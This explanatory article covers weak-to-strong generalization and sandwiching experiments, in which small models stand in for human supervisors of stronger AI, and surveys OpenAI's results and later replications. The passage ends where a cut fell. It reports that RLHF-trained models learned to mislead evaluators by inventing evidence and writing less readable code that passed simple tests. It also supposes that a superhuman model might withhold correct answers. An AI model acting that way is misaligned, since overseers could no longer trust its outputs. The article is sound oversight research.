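# Small language models as stand-ins for humans and superhuman AI in weak-to-strong experiments

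## How can a small model stand in for a human supervisor?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a less capable AI model supplies the training signal for a more capable one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use these experiments to study at small scale how people could supervise future systems far more capable than themselves. A small language model (a program that has learned to predict and produce text) takes the place of the human, and a larger language model takes the place of the superhuman system. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) set out the current design, which is still a common starting point for new work, including theoretical work such as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

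### When people cannot check the work

Much of the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant relies on human feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

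All of this works only if people can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns and colleagues describe an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) raises the same worry about proofs and plans.

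*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) has already measured part of this failure by having people judge the output of language models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, while seeing a model's answer and argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, depending on the set-up, but the share of correct output hardly rose. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on the programs, and from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, in one of the two reading set-ups. The models had learned, among other things, to invent supporting evidence and to write less readable programs that still passed the evaluators' simple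 tests.

These evaluators were at a disadvantage because their time was limited, not because the models were superhuman. The models had only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The study is good evidence that training for approval can make approval and correctness diverge. It doesn't show how far they would diverge if no amount of time were enough to check the work.

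Superhuman models did not exist when OpenAI announced its weak-to-strong experiments in 2023. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, says that nobody could yet directly study how humans would supervise such models. Better models remove only part of the difficulty. To find out whether supervision worked, an experimenter needs correct answers to compare the result with, and nobody can provide them for a task on which the model surpasses every human. Researchers therefore need a task that is too hard for the supervisor but that somebody else can answer correctly.

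### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to get such tasks, which she called sandwiching. It uses a model that knows more about some subject than one group of people but less than a group of experts. The first group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical text than any one doctor reads, but much of it was outdated or wrong, and nothing in the training steered the model towards the good advice. The test would be whether people without medical training could get the good advice out of it and know that they had succeeded.

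Sandwiching is part of scalable oversight, the research into ways to supervise AI that will keep working as the AI becomes more capable than its supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has yet been documented using such a protocol in production. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from experiments.

The AI company Anthropic ran the first experiment on Cotra's pattern. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the full procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep working on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts then check whether they were right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the inner loop. The aim is a technique that works on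 the first attempt without experts to correct it, because people supervising a superhuman system would have no such experts.

Their own test was simpler. The participants could talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a reading test built on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was too short to read the full story. Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it.

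| Accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' test (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, weighted group vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with an unreliable assistant did clearly better than either alone. They developed sensible habits, such as asking for quotations they could look up in the story and asking the model about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question.

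The table covers only four of the five people on each task, though. Bowman and colleagues removed one person per task who had scored far above the others without help (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY), because someone that good is no longer a non-expert. This fits the design, but it also removes the people whom the assistant was least likely to help. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after every question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could count on. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY, which is far too low for high-stakes supervision.

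Researchers still design sandwiching experiments with human participants in mind. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to software planning. A user who lacks development expertise and cannot fully say what they want directs a model that writes the plan. An expert evaluator judges only the finished plan and does not help write it.

### Replacing the human

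Work with human participants is slow. Samuel Bowman, who led the Anthropic experiment, estimated in 2022 that setting up a sandwiching study large enough to give clear quantitative results usually took several weeks. Each question takes a person tens of minutes of concentration, and the procedure needs several rounds of piloting before it works. Colleagues kept asking Bowman whether a weaker language model could take the non-expert's place. He found it hard to give a decisive reason against this in any particular case, and he called the variant artificial sandwiching.

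One of his examples was a debate in which two capable models argue for different answers to an exam question and a small model picks the winner. In another, a model that can read only a short stretch of text questions a model that has read the whole document. Either experiment would take hours instead of weeks. The substitution also widens the choice of tasks a little, since researchers can use any task that a weakened model cannot solve alone, as long as that model is still capable enough to play the human's part.

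Bowman's main doubt was that a small and a large version of the same assistant may have the same goals and differ only in ability. If so, the small one can succeed trivially by handing the task to the large one and accepting its answer, with no need for oversight. An experimenter could add a conflict on purpose, for example by instructing one debater to defend a wrong answer, but that helps only with protocols that include an open adversary. Artificial sandwiching also gives researchers no practice with real people, or with the particular ways in which the goals of people and language models differ. Bowman saw it as a quick first check on ideas that would later be tested with humans, and kept the human version as his own priority.

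Cotra's original proposal was even stricter. Her rule of thumb was that a project without human feedback or demonstrations probably did not count. She reasoned that if a model can become superhuman at a task without human input, the task probably has a simple success criterion or a ready-made dataset, and such tasks are the easiest to supervise. This is a reasonable objection to the weak-to-strong experiments that followed, because they use ready-made datasets.

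### The three training runs

Burns and colleagues kept the weaker model in the human's role, but their supervisor only supplies answers for the stronger model to train on, without questioning it or reading its arguments. They present this as a complement to scalable oversight. Oversight research tries to improve the supervision, while they ask how well a model can do when the supervision stays poor.

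Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This is called pretraining. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but does not readily follow instructions. Finetuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples to teach the model a particular task or style of response. A label is the answer attached to one of these examples, such as "true" or "false" for a claim in a science quiz.

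For any task with known answers, the experiment then goes like this:

1. The researchers finetune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It answers a fresh set of examples, and its answers, errors included, become the weak labels.
2. They finetune a larger base model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. It never sees the correct labels during this training.
3. They finetune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, the result the large model reaches when the supervision is good.

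All three models then take the same test, and the researchers mark it with the correct answers. They report the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that stays at 60% gets 0, and one that reaches 80% gets 1. A student that scores below its supervisor gets a negative value. Because PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, it becomes unstable when that gap is small.

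Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so the large model would naturally learn to copy the small one and score no higher than 0. Alignment researchers call this imitation. Burns and colleagues expected a higher score because of what the large model already knows. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then doesn't have to teach a new skill. Its labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the task requires, and rough labels may be enough for that. Drawing out an ability that a model already has is called elicitation.

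The ceiling run, Run 3, makes this idea measurable. Bowman and colleagues had defined a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as finetuning on good examples, makes it perform well, and as misaligned if it is capable but does poorly when simply asked. Run 3 is such an intervention. PGR then measures how much of the student's demonstrated ability, beyond its supervisor's, it showed under poor supervision. In the 2023 experiments, students usually beat their supervisors, though by amounts that varied greatly between kinds of task.

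One of those tasks was reward modelling, in which the student had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, with only a small model's guesses to learn from. This task comes closest to the practical use the OpenAI group had in mind. If weak supervision could produce a reward model better than the supervisor, that reward model could then train other systems whose behaviour people cannot rate.

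A small model can also supervise by criticising. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the strong model answers first, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The argument for this approach is that pointing out a possible flaw is easier for a supervisor than solving the problem or deciding who is right.

### Why researchers use the proxy

The design needs no human participants, so researchers can test one idea after another quickly. It works with any task that has an answer key and any pair of models of unequal ability, so groups without access to the most expensive systems can use it. Burns and colleagues add that success would be useful immediately, because training a strong model with only weak supervision would be more convenient than today's training.

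Experiments that use a small model as the supervisor can be quick and cheap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents, nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6, ran the experiments and tried to raise the PGR of one pair of models. They worked for 800 hours in total over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, which was possible because a server scored every attempt automatically. The supervisor had about half a billion parameters and the student about 4 billion. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives three reasons for choosing this pair: the gap in performance was substantial, the small model did better than chance on the tasks, and finetuning runs took under two hours. These are good reasons for choosing a pair to experiment on, but none of them is that the small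 model resembles a human supervisor.

### What the proxy assumes

Anthropic describes the weak model as a stand-in for humans and the strong model as a stand-in for future systems far more intelligent than the people overseeing them. The inference being tested is that findings about the small and large models will also hold for humans and superhuman models. This inference rests on several assumptions, each of which could fail even if the others hold.

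Using a small model as the supervisor assumes that its labels resemble human labels in the respects that affect the student. These include how many errors the supervisor makes, which examples it gets wrong, and whether the errors follow a pattern, because a student can learn a pattern and reproduce it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of today's weak models may differ in kind from those of people. They suggest checking this directly by having third-grade schoolchildren supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar. Wen, Zhong and colleagues show that a stand-in can be checked. In their RLHF training, they replaced human judgement of programs with whether a program passed the two simplest available tests. The test results correlated with their human evaluators' judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one human and another. The same measurement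 would be useful for a small language model in the human's role. Where the supervisor reads arguments and chooses between them, as in a debate, the model's judgement of arguments must also resemble a human's.

The student also has to resemble a superhuman model, and Burns and colleagues name two differences that could make their own results look too good. The first is that a future model may easily imitate a human supervisor, because it will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas today's large models have had no comparable practice at predicting small models. The second is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining text probably includes human writing on the test tasks or similar ones, but nobody will have written down the answers to problems that only a superhuman system can solve. Experimenters can score the student because people know the answers, which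 also makes it likely that the pretraining text contained something like them. Bowman raises a further doubt about motive, since a superhuman system might have a reason to withhold correct answers and the student in a three-run experiment has no evident one.

The experiment also assumes that the capability gap between the small and large models is comparable to the gap between humans and superhuman AI, or at least that results follow a trend researchers can extrapolate. The OpenAI models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a person and a superhuman system, and compute may not be the right unit for the comparison.

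The remaining assumption is that a training technique that raises PGR on a small pair of models will also help on larger models, and eventually with human supervisors. The PGR values themselves need not carry over. It would be enough if the techniques that do best on small pairs were also among the better ones later on. This assumption is separate from the others, because even researchers using a small model that erred exactly as people do could settle on a technique that depends on some quirk of one dataset or one pair of models.

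## What did the first weak-to-strong experiments find?

OpenAI published the first experiments of this design in December 2023. Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differed in size. The largest was GPT-4 itself, and the smallest had received roughly one ten-millionth as much pretraining compute. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

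### Three tasks, three trends

The first group of tasks was 22 public language datasets covering ethics, common sense, logical inference and sentiment. The researchers turned each one into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of both answers, so that guessing scores 50%. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one of the options. The supervisor trained on one half of each dataset and labelled the other half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, such as 0.7 for "probably yes".

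The chess task used puzzles from the website lichess.org. The model read the moves of a game so far and had to write the best next move, so each label was a single move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles, and the student learned from another 50,000 that the supervisor had answered. The test used 5,000 more.

The reward modelling experiments used OpenAI's own comparison data for ChatGPT, again with probabilities as labels. The table shows results for students simply trained on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues give PGR as a percentage, so 50% means a PGR of 0.5.

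| Task | PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | above 20% even at very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% at some small gaps | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | stays low |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, even though training rewarded them only for matching the supervisor. But a positive PGR does not always mean that training improved the student. The GPT-4 models had seen chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without finetuning. Some large students trained on labels from much smaller supervisors ended up worse at chess than they had been before finetuning. PGR does not measure this decline, because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, not with its own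 performance before finetuning.

PGR can fall even if larger students do no worse, because the ceiling can rise. If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 30% and the ceiling 40%, PGR is 50%. A larger student that also solves 30%, but could have reached 60% with correct labels, has a PGR of 25%. On chess, the students' accuracy levelled off as they got larger, while the ceiling kept rising.

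### Why one curve cannot be extended

Predictions of how well human labels would work for a superhuman student depend on which of these trends is extended to a larger gap between supervisor and student. The language tasks suggest that plain training would recover at least half of the performance gap, while chess suggests a PGR near zero and reward modelling a PGR of about 10%. All three predictions come from the same family of models and the same measure of the supervisor-student gap, so the difference in compute alone cannot determine the outcome.

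The results evidently depend a great deal on the task, but the experiments cannot show which feature of the task is responsible, because the three tasks differ in several ways. In chess the model has to write a move, whereas in the other two it chooses between two answers. Students went through the training data twice for the language tasks, five times for chess and once for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

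One plausible explanation is that the language abilities were very easy to draw out. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after finetuning on correct labels. The researchers suspect that pretraining leakage contributed. If so, the most encouraging trend comes from the tasks that least resemble supervising a superhuman system. The task closest to real alignment training gave the worst result, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

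### Letting the student disagree

The OpenAI group's most successful improvement changed what the student trains towards. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Ordinary finetuning uses cross-entropy (CE), which grows as the student's predicted probability moves away from the label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a penalty for moving away from the student's own current answer:

Loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's hardened answer)

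The hardened answer is the student's prediction rounded to a plain yes (1) or no (0). The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula amounts to training on a blended label:

Target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened answer

If the supervisor gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8, plain training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75 and the student's answer hardened to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still rates the claim as probably true. When the two agree, the target only makes the student more certain.

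Two details keep the student from just confirming its initial beliefs. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the weak labels dominate while the student is learning the task. The cut-off between yes and no also adjusts so that half of each batch counts as yes, which stops the student from drifting towards giving the same answer every time. This adjustment works because the researchers had balanced the datasets, and it is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which excludes writing chess moves.

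At the widest gap, with the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. The researchers held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing the method, so these results are unlikely to come from tuning it to the test.

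The method made small students slightly worse than plain training did. It also helped little, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. This makes sense because the confidence loss strengthens the student's own answers, which is useful only if those answers are better than the supervisor's. With GPT-4 and a tiny supervisor on ordinary language questions, they very likely were. But the loss would also reinforce a student's confident misconception in the same way.

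### Climbing in small steps

Chess gave good results at small gaps and poor ones at large gaps, which suggests replacing one large step with several small ones. Alignment researchers had long discussed this idea under the name bootstrapping: people align a slightly superhuman model, use it to help align a more capable one, and continue from there. Burns and colleagues tried it with two intermediate sizes:

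1. The smallest model labels a set of puzzles, and a somewhat larger model trains on those labels.
2. That model labels 50,000 new puzzles, and a third, larger model trains on them.
3. The third model labels another new set for the largest model.

If each student surpasses its supervisor, each round of labels is better than the one before. This happened on the chess task, where the final student's accuracy kept rising with its size instead of levelling off, and the largest students gained the most.

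In preliminary runs, dividing the gap between supervisor and student into smaller steps produced only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. These tasks had shown no penalty for a large gap, so there was none for smaller steps to remove. This matters for plans to use each generation of AI to help align the next. Small steps help where the size of the gap is the problem, but in reward modelling the student recovered little even when the gap was small.

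### Making the task familiar

For reward modelling, the group tried to make the model's relevant knowledge easier to elicit before training it on weak labels. They removed people's preferences from the ChatGPT comparison data and trained the base model to predict the text of the conversations and responses word by word. The student then trained on the weak labels. They call the extra unsupervised step, which needs no labels, generative finetuning. The data included the responses people had ranked worst, so this step should not have revealed the preferences directly.

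The extra step also improves a model trained on correct labels, so the researchers applied it to the ceiling model too. Against this higher ceiling, PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. Students much stronger than their supervisors also tended to fit the supervisors' errors late in training. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 30 to 40%. They could identify that moment only by checking the correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have, so the figure indicates what an ideal stopping rule could achieve.

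Burns and colleagues acknowledge that generative finetuning also leaks information to the student. People or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so a student that learns to predict them learns something about what good answers look like.

Several standard techniques helped little. The researchers tried limiting how much finetuning could change the student, averaging its parameters over the course of training, rephrasing the questions and asking for consistent answers, and using loss functions designed for noisy labels. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were. The researchers did not tune these methods thoroughly, so the negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones.

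### Does the effect appear in other model families?

OpenAI's models and its reward-modelling data were private, so outside groups could check the findings only on other models. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with two openly available models from different developers. Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, supervised Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. The group used 25 datasets, including OpenAI's 22. On four of these, every model scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

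This is the clearest confirmation of the basic effect, with two qualifications. The group's standard runs already included the confidence loss, though leaving it out made only a small difference. The group also measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. OpenAI used accuracy, so the PGR values are not directly comparable.

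Later work has used EleutherAI's set-up as a template. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applied it to 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 of the language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. It illustrates the puzzle with a student that starts at 60% accuracy, trains on the labels of a supervisor with 70% accuracy, and reaches 75%.

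Other students start out far ahead of their supervisors, which makes PGR overstate how well weak supervision worked. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the missing starting scores for students from two open model families, OLMo2 and Qwen3, trained on science and common-sense questions and on chess puzzles. Instead of PGR, it uses "recovery", which is the student's improvement over its untrained score divided by the improvement that correct labels produce. The published scores can also be used to calculate PGR. All figures in the table are percentages, for students trained on randomly chosen weak labels.

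| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student before training | After weak labels | After correct labels | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge questions* | | | | | | |
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 85 | 48 |
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 83 | 12 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 97 | 87 |
| *Chess puzzles* | | | | | | |
| OLMo2 1B → 7B | 28.5 | 0 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 35 | 70 |
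| OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 38 | 70 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 95 | 95 |

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student has a PGR of 83% on the knowledge questions, but training on weak labels improved its score by less than one point. The student had nearly all of its lead over the supervisor before this training, partly because the supervisor on these questions was a small model that, unlike OpenAI's supervisors, had not been finetuned.

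The chess rows have a different problem. Every student scored 0 before training, so the students must have learned from the weak labels, among other things, how to give an answer the test would accept. That would help explain how a supervisor that solved 6.9% of the puzzles could produce a student that solved 38.1%. The high PGR is therefore poor evidence that a weak supervisor can teach good chess.

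OpenAI's downward trend on chess did not reappear here. PGR was 35% and 38% for the two larger OLMo2 students. For the four larger Qwen3 students, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, it was 94%, 68%, 89% and 95%. These models cover a far narrower range than OpenAI's, so the results do not refute the original trend, but they show that using chess as the task is not enough to produce it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which studied aligning models to preferences, found a pattern closer to OpenAI's chess result. Its training method brought larger gains when the two models were close in size. For example, gains were larger when one 7-billion-parameter model supervised another than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised.

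### Reward modelling gives no stable answer

OpenAI's discouraging 10% for reward modelling can now be compared with results on open data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. On each dataset, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion.

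With plain training on weak labels, the Llama students beat their supervisors on all six datasets, with PGRs between 32% and 146%. The Qwen3 students did worse than their supervisors on three. Their PGRs ranged from −89% to about 1,000%, and the largest came from a 0.8-point improvement where the gap was less than 0.1 points.

The figures of Le and colleagues imply that the Llama students trained on weak labels beat their supervisors by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with the 3.1 points they would have gained from correct labels. The Qwen3 students would have beaten their supervisors by 1.3 points on average with correct labels, but scored 0.2 points below them with weak labels. With the same datasets and training method, the Llama students did far better than OpenAI's students and the Qwen3 students did worse. The Llama students had an advantage over OpenAI's base models because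 they were instruction-tuned versions that had already trained on conversations, much as in generative finetuning. Whatever the cause, these results do not support treating 10% as a general figure for reward modelling, and they show that a student does not always surpass its supervisor.

When the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling is small, PGR is very sensitive to small changes in either score. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) illustrates this with a mathematics test of 500 questions, each worth 0.2 percentage points. The supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, so a single question moves PGR by more than 2 points. If the gap were only one point, each question would move PGR by 20 points. On a larger test of 5,000 questions, the supervisor scored 9.34% and the ceiling was 20.12%, which made the gap almost a third wider.

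Most experiments also test the student on the same kind of data it trained on. Le and colleagues tested their reward models on the other datasets about the same quality as well, for instance training on one set of helpfulness preferences and testing on another. Plainly trained students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on these other datasets, compared with 1.0 on familiar data. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points. Most of the shortfall also appeared in students trained on correct labels, so it comes largely from the change of dataset.

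A change of data also hurt results in text classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared eight training methods under such a change. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, six of the eight methods had PGRs between −29% and 11%. A Qwen2.5 pair did better, with most methods between 17% and 33%, but one method left the student well below its supervisor in both families. The best method still had PGRs of 75% with the Llama pair and 86% with the Qwen2.5 pair.

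### Which improvements held up?

The confidence loss has had little success outside OpenAI. In EleutherAI's experiments, it beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). In Le and colleagues' reward modelling results, it beat plain training in six of twelve comparisons and did worse in the other six.

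Neither result contradicts OpenAI's original claim. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's curves and found that the confidence loss made little difference at that point in OpenAI's results too. The estimate depends on a guess about the size of GPT-4, but it fits OpenAI's finding that the method is most useful for very large students with very small supervisors. The evidence for a large improvement therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI's own experiments. Researchers who test such methods only on small models could easily discard one that works at a larger scale, or adopt one that doesn't.

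EleutherAI's other attempts brought no consistent benefit. The group tried having the trained student relabel its own data and training a fresh copy on the new labels. It also tried training only on examples the student was unsure about, and using simple classifiers to replace or remove suspicious labels. These classifiers were fitted to the student's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap to the ceiling is knowledge that only correct labels can teach, and no elicitation method could close it. The experiments don't rule out the simpler explanation that these methods were poor.

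Removing bad labels can work with a better detector. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was right, and kept only the answers the network rated highest. On chess, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student rose from 38.1% to 44.1%. Selecting labels by the supervisor's own confidence gave the same student 37.5%, slightly worse than choosing at random, which is consistent with OpenAI's disappointing results.

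The filtered student also outscored the supposed ceiling of 39.9%. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, which were easier than average. A student trained on the same puzzles, but with the correct moves from the dataset instead of the supervisor's, scored 43.6%. The strong ceiling therefore depends on the training examples, and a student trained on a better selection can exceed it. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak supervisors, also reports a PGR above 100%, for GPT-2-medium supervising GPT-2-large. When the smallest GPT-2 supervised students of GPT-2-xl size or larger, more accurate supervisors did not improve the students' generalisation from easy to hard questions.

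Bootstrapping has also improved results in a later chess experiment, but by less than in the original. Uzunoğlu and colleagues passed labels up a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Without filtering, the chain raised the largest student's score only from 38.1% to 39.1%, and the 4-billion-parameter student's from 27.0% to 30.1%. With filtering at every step, the largest student's score rose from 44.1% to 48.2%. However, the filters were trained on chess puzzles with known answers, so the filtered chain depended on correct labels from the same task.

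## What capability gap does a difference in model size measure?

Within one family of models, size is a good guide to ability. In OpenAI's family, larger models had also received more pretraining compute and usually did better on the tasks. Size is a much weaker guide when comparing models from different families. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) lists the ratings of 14 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2 with 72 billion had almost the same rating (1192 and 1187), while two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama were 48 points apart.

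Researchers therefore also create or measure the gap in other ways, each of which reproduces only some features of the gap between a person and a superhuman system.

| Gap in | What it shares with the gap between a person and a superhuman system | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The stronger side is better at many things at once | People have no training compute, and their strengths differ from a model's |
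| Task accuracy | People and models can take the same test | Ability at anything outside the test, and tasks without known answers |
| Game rating (Elo) | The stronger side can work against its supervisor | Whatever the particular game doesn't require |
| Hidden information | The supervisor cannot check some claims directly | Reasoning that the supervisor could not follow even with all the facts |
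| Task difficulty | The supervisor can label only the easier tasks | Errors in the labels, and tasks that are too hard for everyone |

### Why a person has no fixed place on a compute axis

The models of Burns and colleagues spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. To place a person on the same scale, a researcher would have to find a model that performs as well as the person and use that model's compute. The result depends on the task. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post by a member of the OpenAI group, gives the example that GPT-4 would beat any human at trivia but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. People would therefore be placed far below GPT-4 if judged by trivia, but above it if judged by arithmetic.

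Even within a single kind of work, the same person's abilities can correspond to models trained with very different amounts of compute. According to the same post, OpenAI saw this in its experiments with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The hired workers' ability to judge responses corresponded to a model with roughly 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute than their ability to write good ones.

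A person can also be weaker than a model overall and still improve its answers. In Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching test, participants working alone scored 57.2% on the MMLU exam questions, and the chat assistant scored 65.6% at its best. Together they scored 75.4%, so they must have differed in what they knew or in the mistakes they made. A small model from the student's own family probably has far fewer skills in which it beats the larger model. An experimenter who picks a supervisor by compute gets a student that is better at nearly everything, whereas a human supervisor would be far behind on some skills and ahead on others.

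### The assumption of four orders of magnitude

The OpenAI group planned to align the first AI model that could do alignment research, then use that model to work out how to align far more capable ones. Burns and colleagues assumed that this first model would be only moderately superhuman, so their methods would need to bridge a gap between supervisor and student of at most about four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were additional compute. The experiments covered a much wider range than this factor of 10,000.

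The blog post roughly estimates how these four orders of magnitude could be covered. Plain training on weak labels might cover one. Because judging work is easier than doing it, another one or two might be covered, which leaves one or two for scalable oversight and other techniques. Superintelligence would be more than ten orders of magnitude above human level, and the plan leaves that problem to the automated researchers. The post's author calls the figure of four a "rough educated guess" with sizeable error bars, and Burns and colleagues do not claim that their assumptions are valid by default.

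The most serious objection comes from the post itself. A model can replace human alignment researchers only when it is at least as good as they are at every relevant task, including those that are hardest for models. By then it will probably be much better than they are at many other tasks. The gap between the model and its supervisors could easily exceed four orders of magnitude, and most of it would be in the areas where the model is strongest.

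Equal ratios of compute also don't produce equal results. On OpenAI's language tasks, PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. A gap of four orders of magnitude between two small models may therefore have little in common with a gap of the same size between a person and a superhuman model. The reward modelling results raise doubts about even the first item in the budget, since plain training recovered little of the performance gap even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute.

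In their plan, Burns and colleagues also assume that moderately superhuman models will exist for long enough to finish the research before much more capable systems arrive. If AI progress is too fast for that, the relevant gap is the larger one between humans and those more capable systems.

### When people and models take the same test

Measuring capability by accuracy avoids having to place people on a compute axis, because people and models can answer the same questions. In some fields, models already score well above the people who would grade them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people and language models to choose between a true and a false statement about ten scientific and technological developments. They picked topics that the general public was unlikely to know well, including supersonic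 aviation and mirror life, and none of the participants was an expert in the relevant field.

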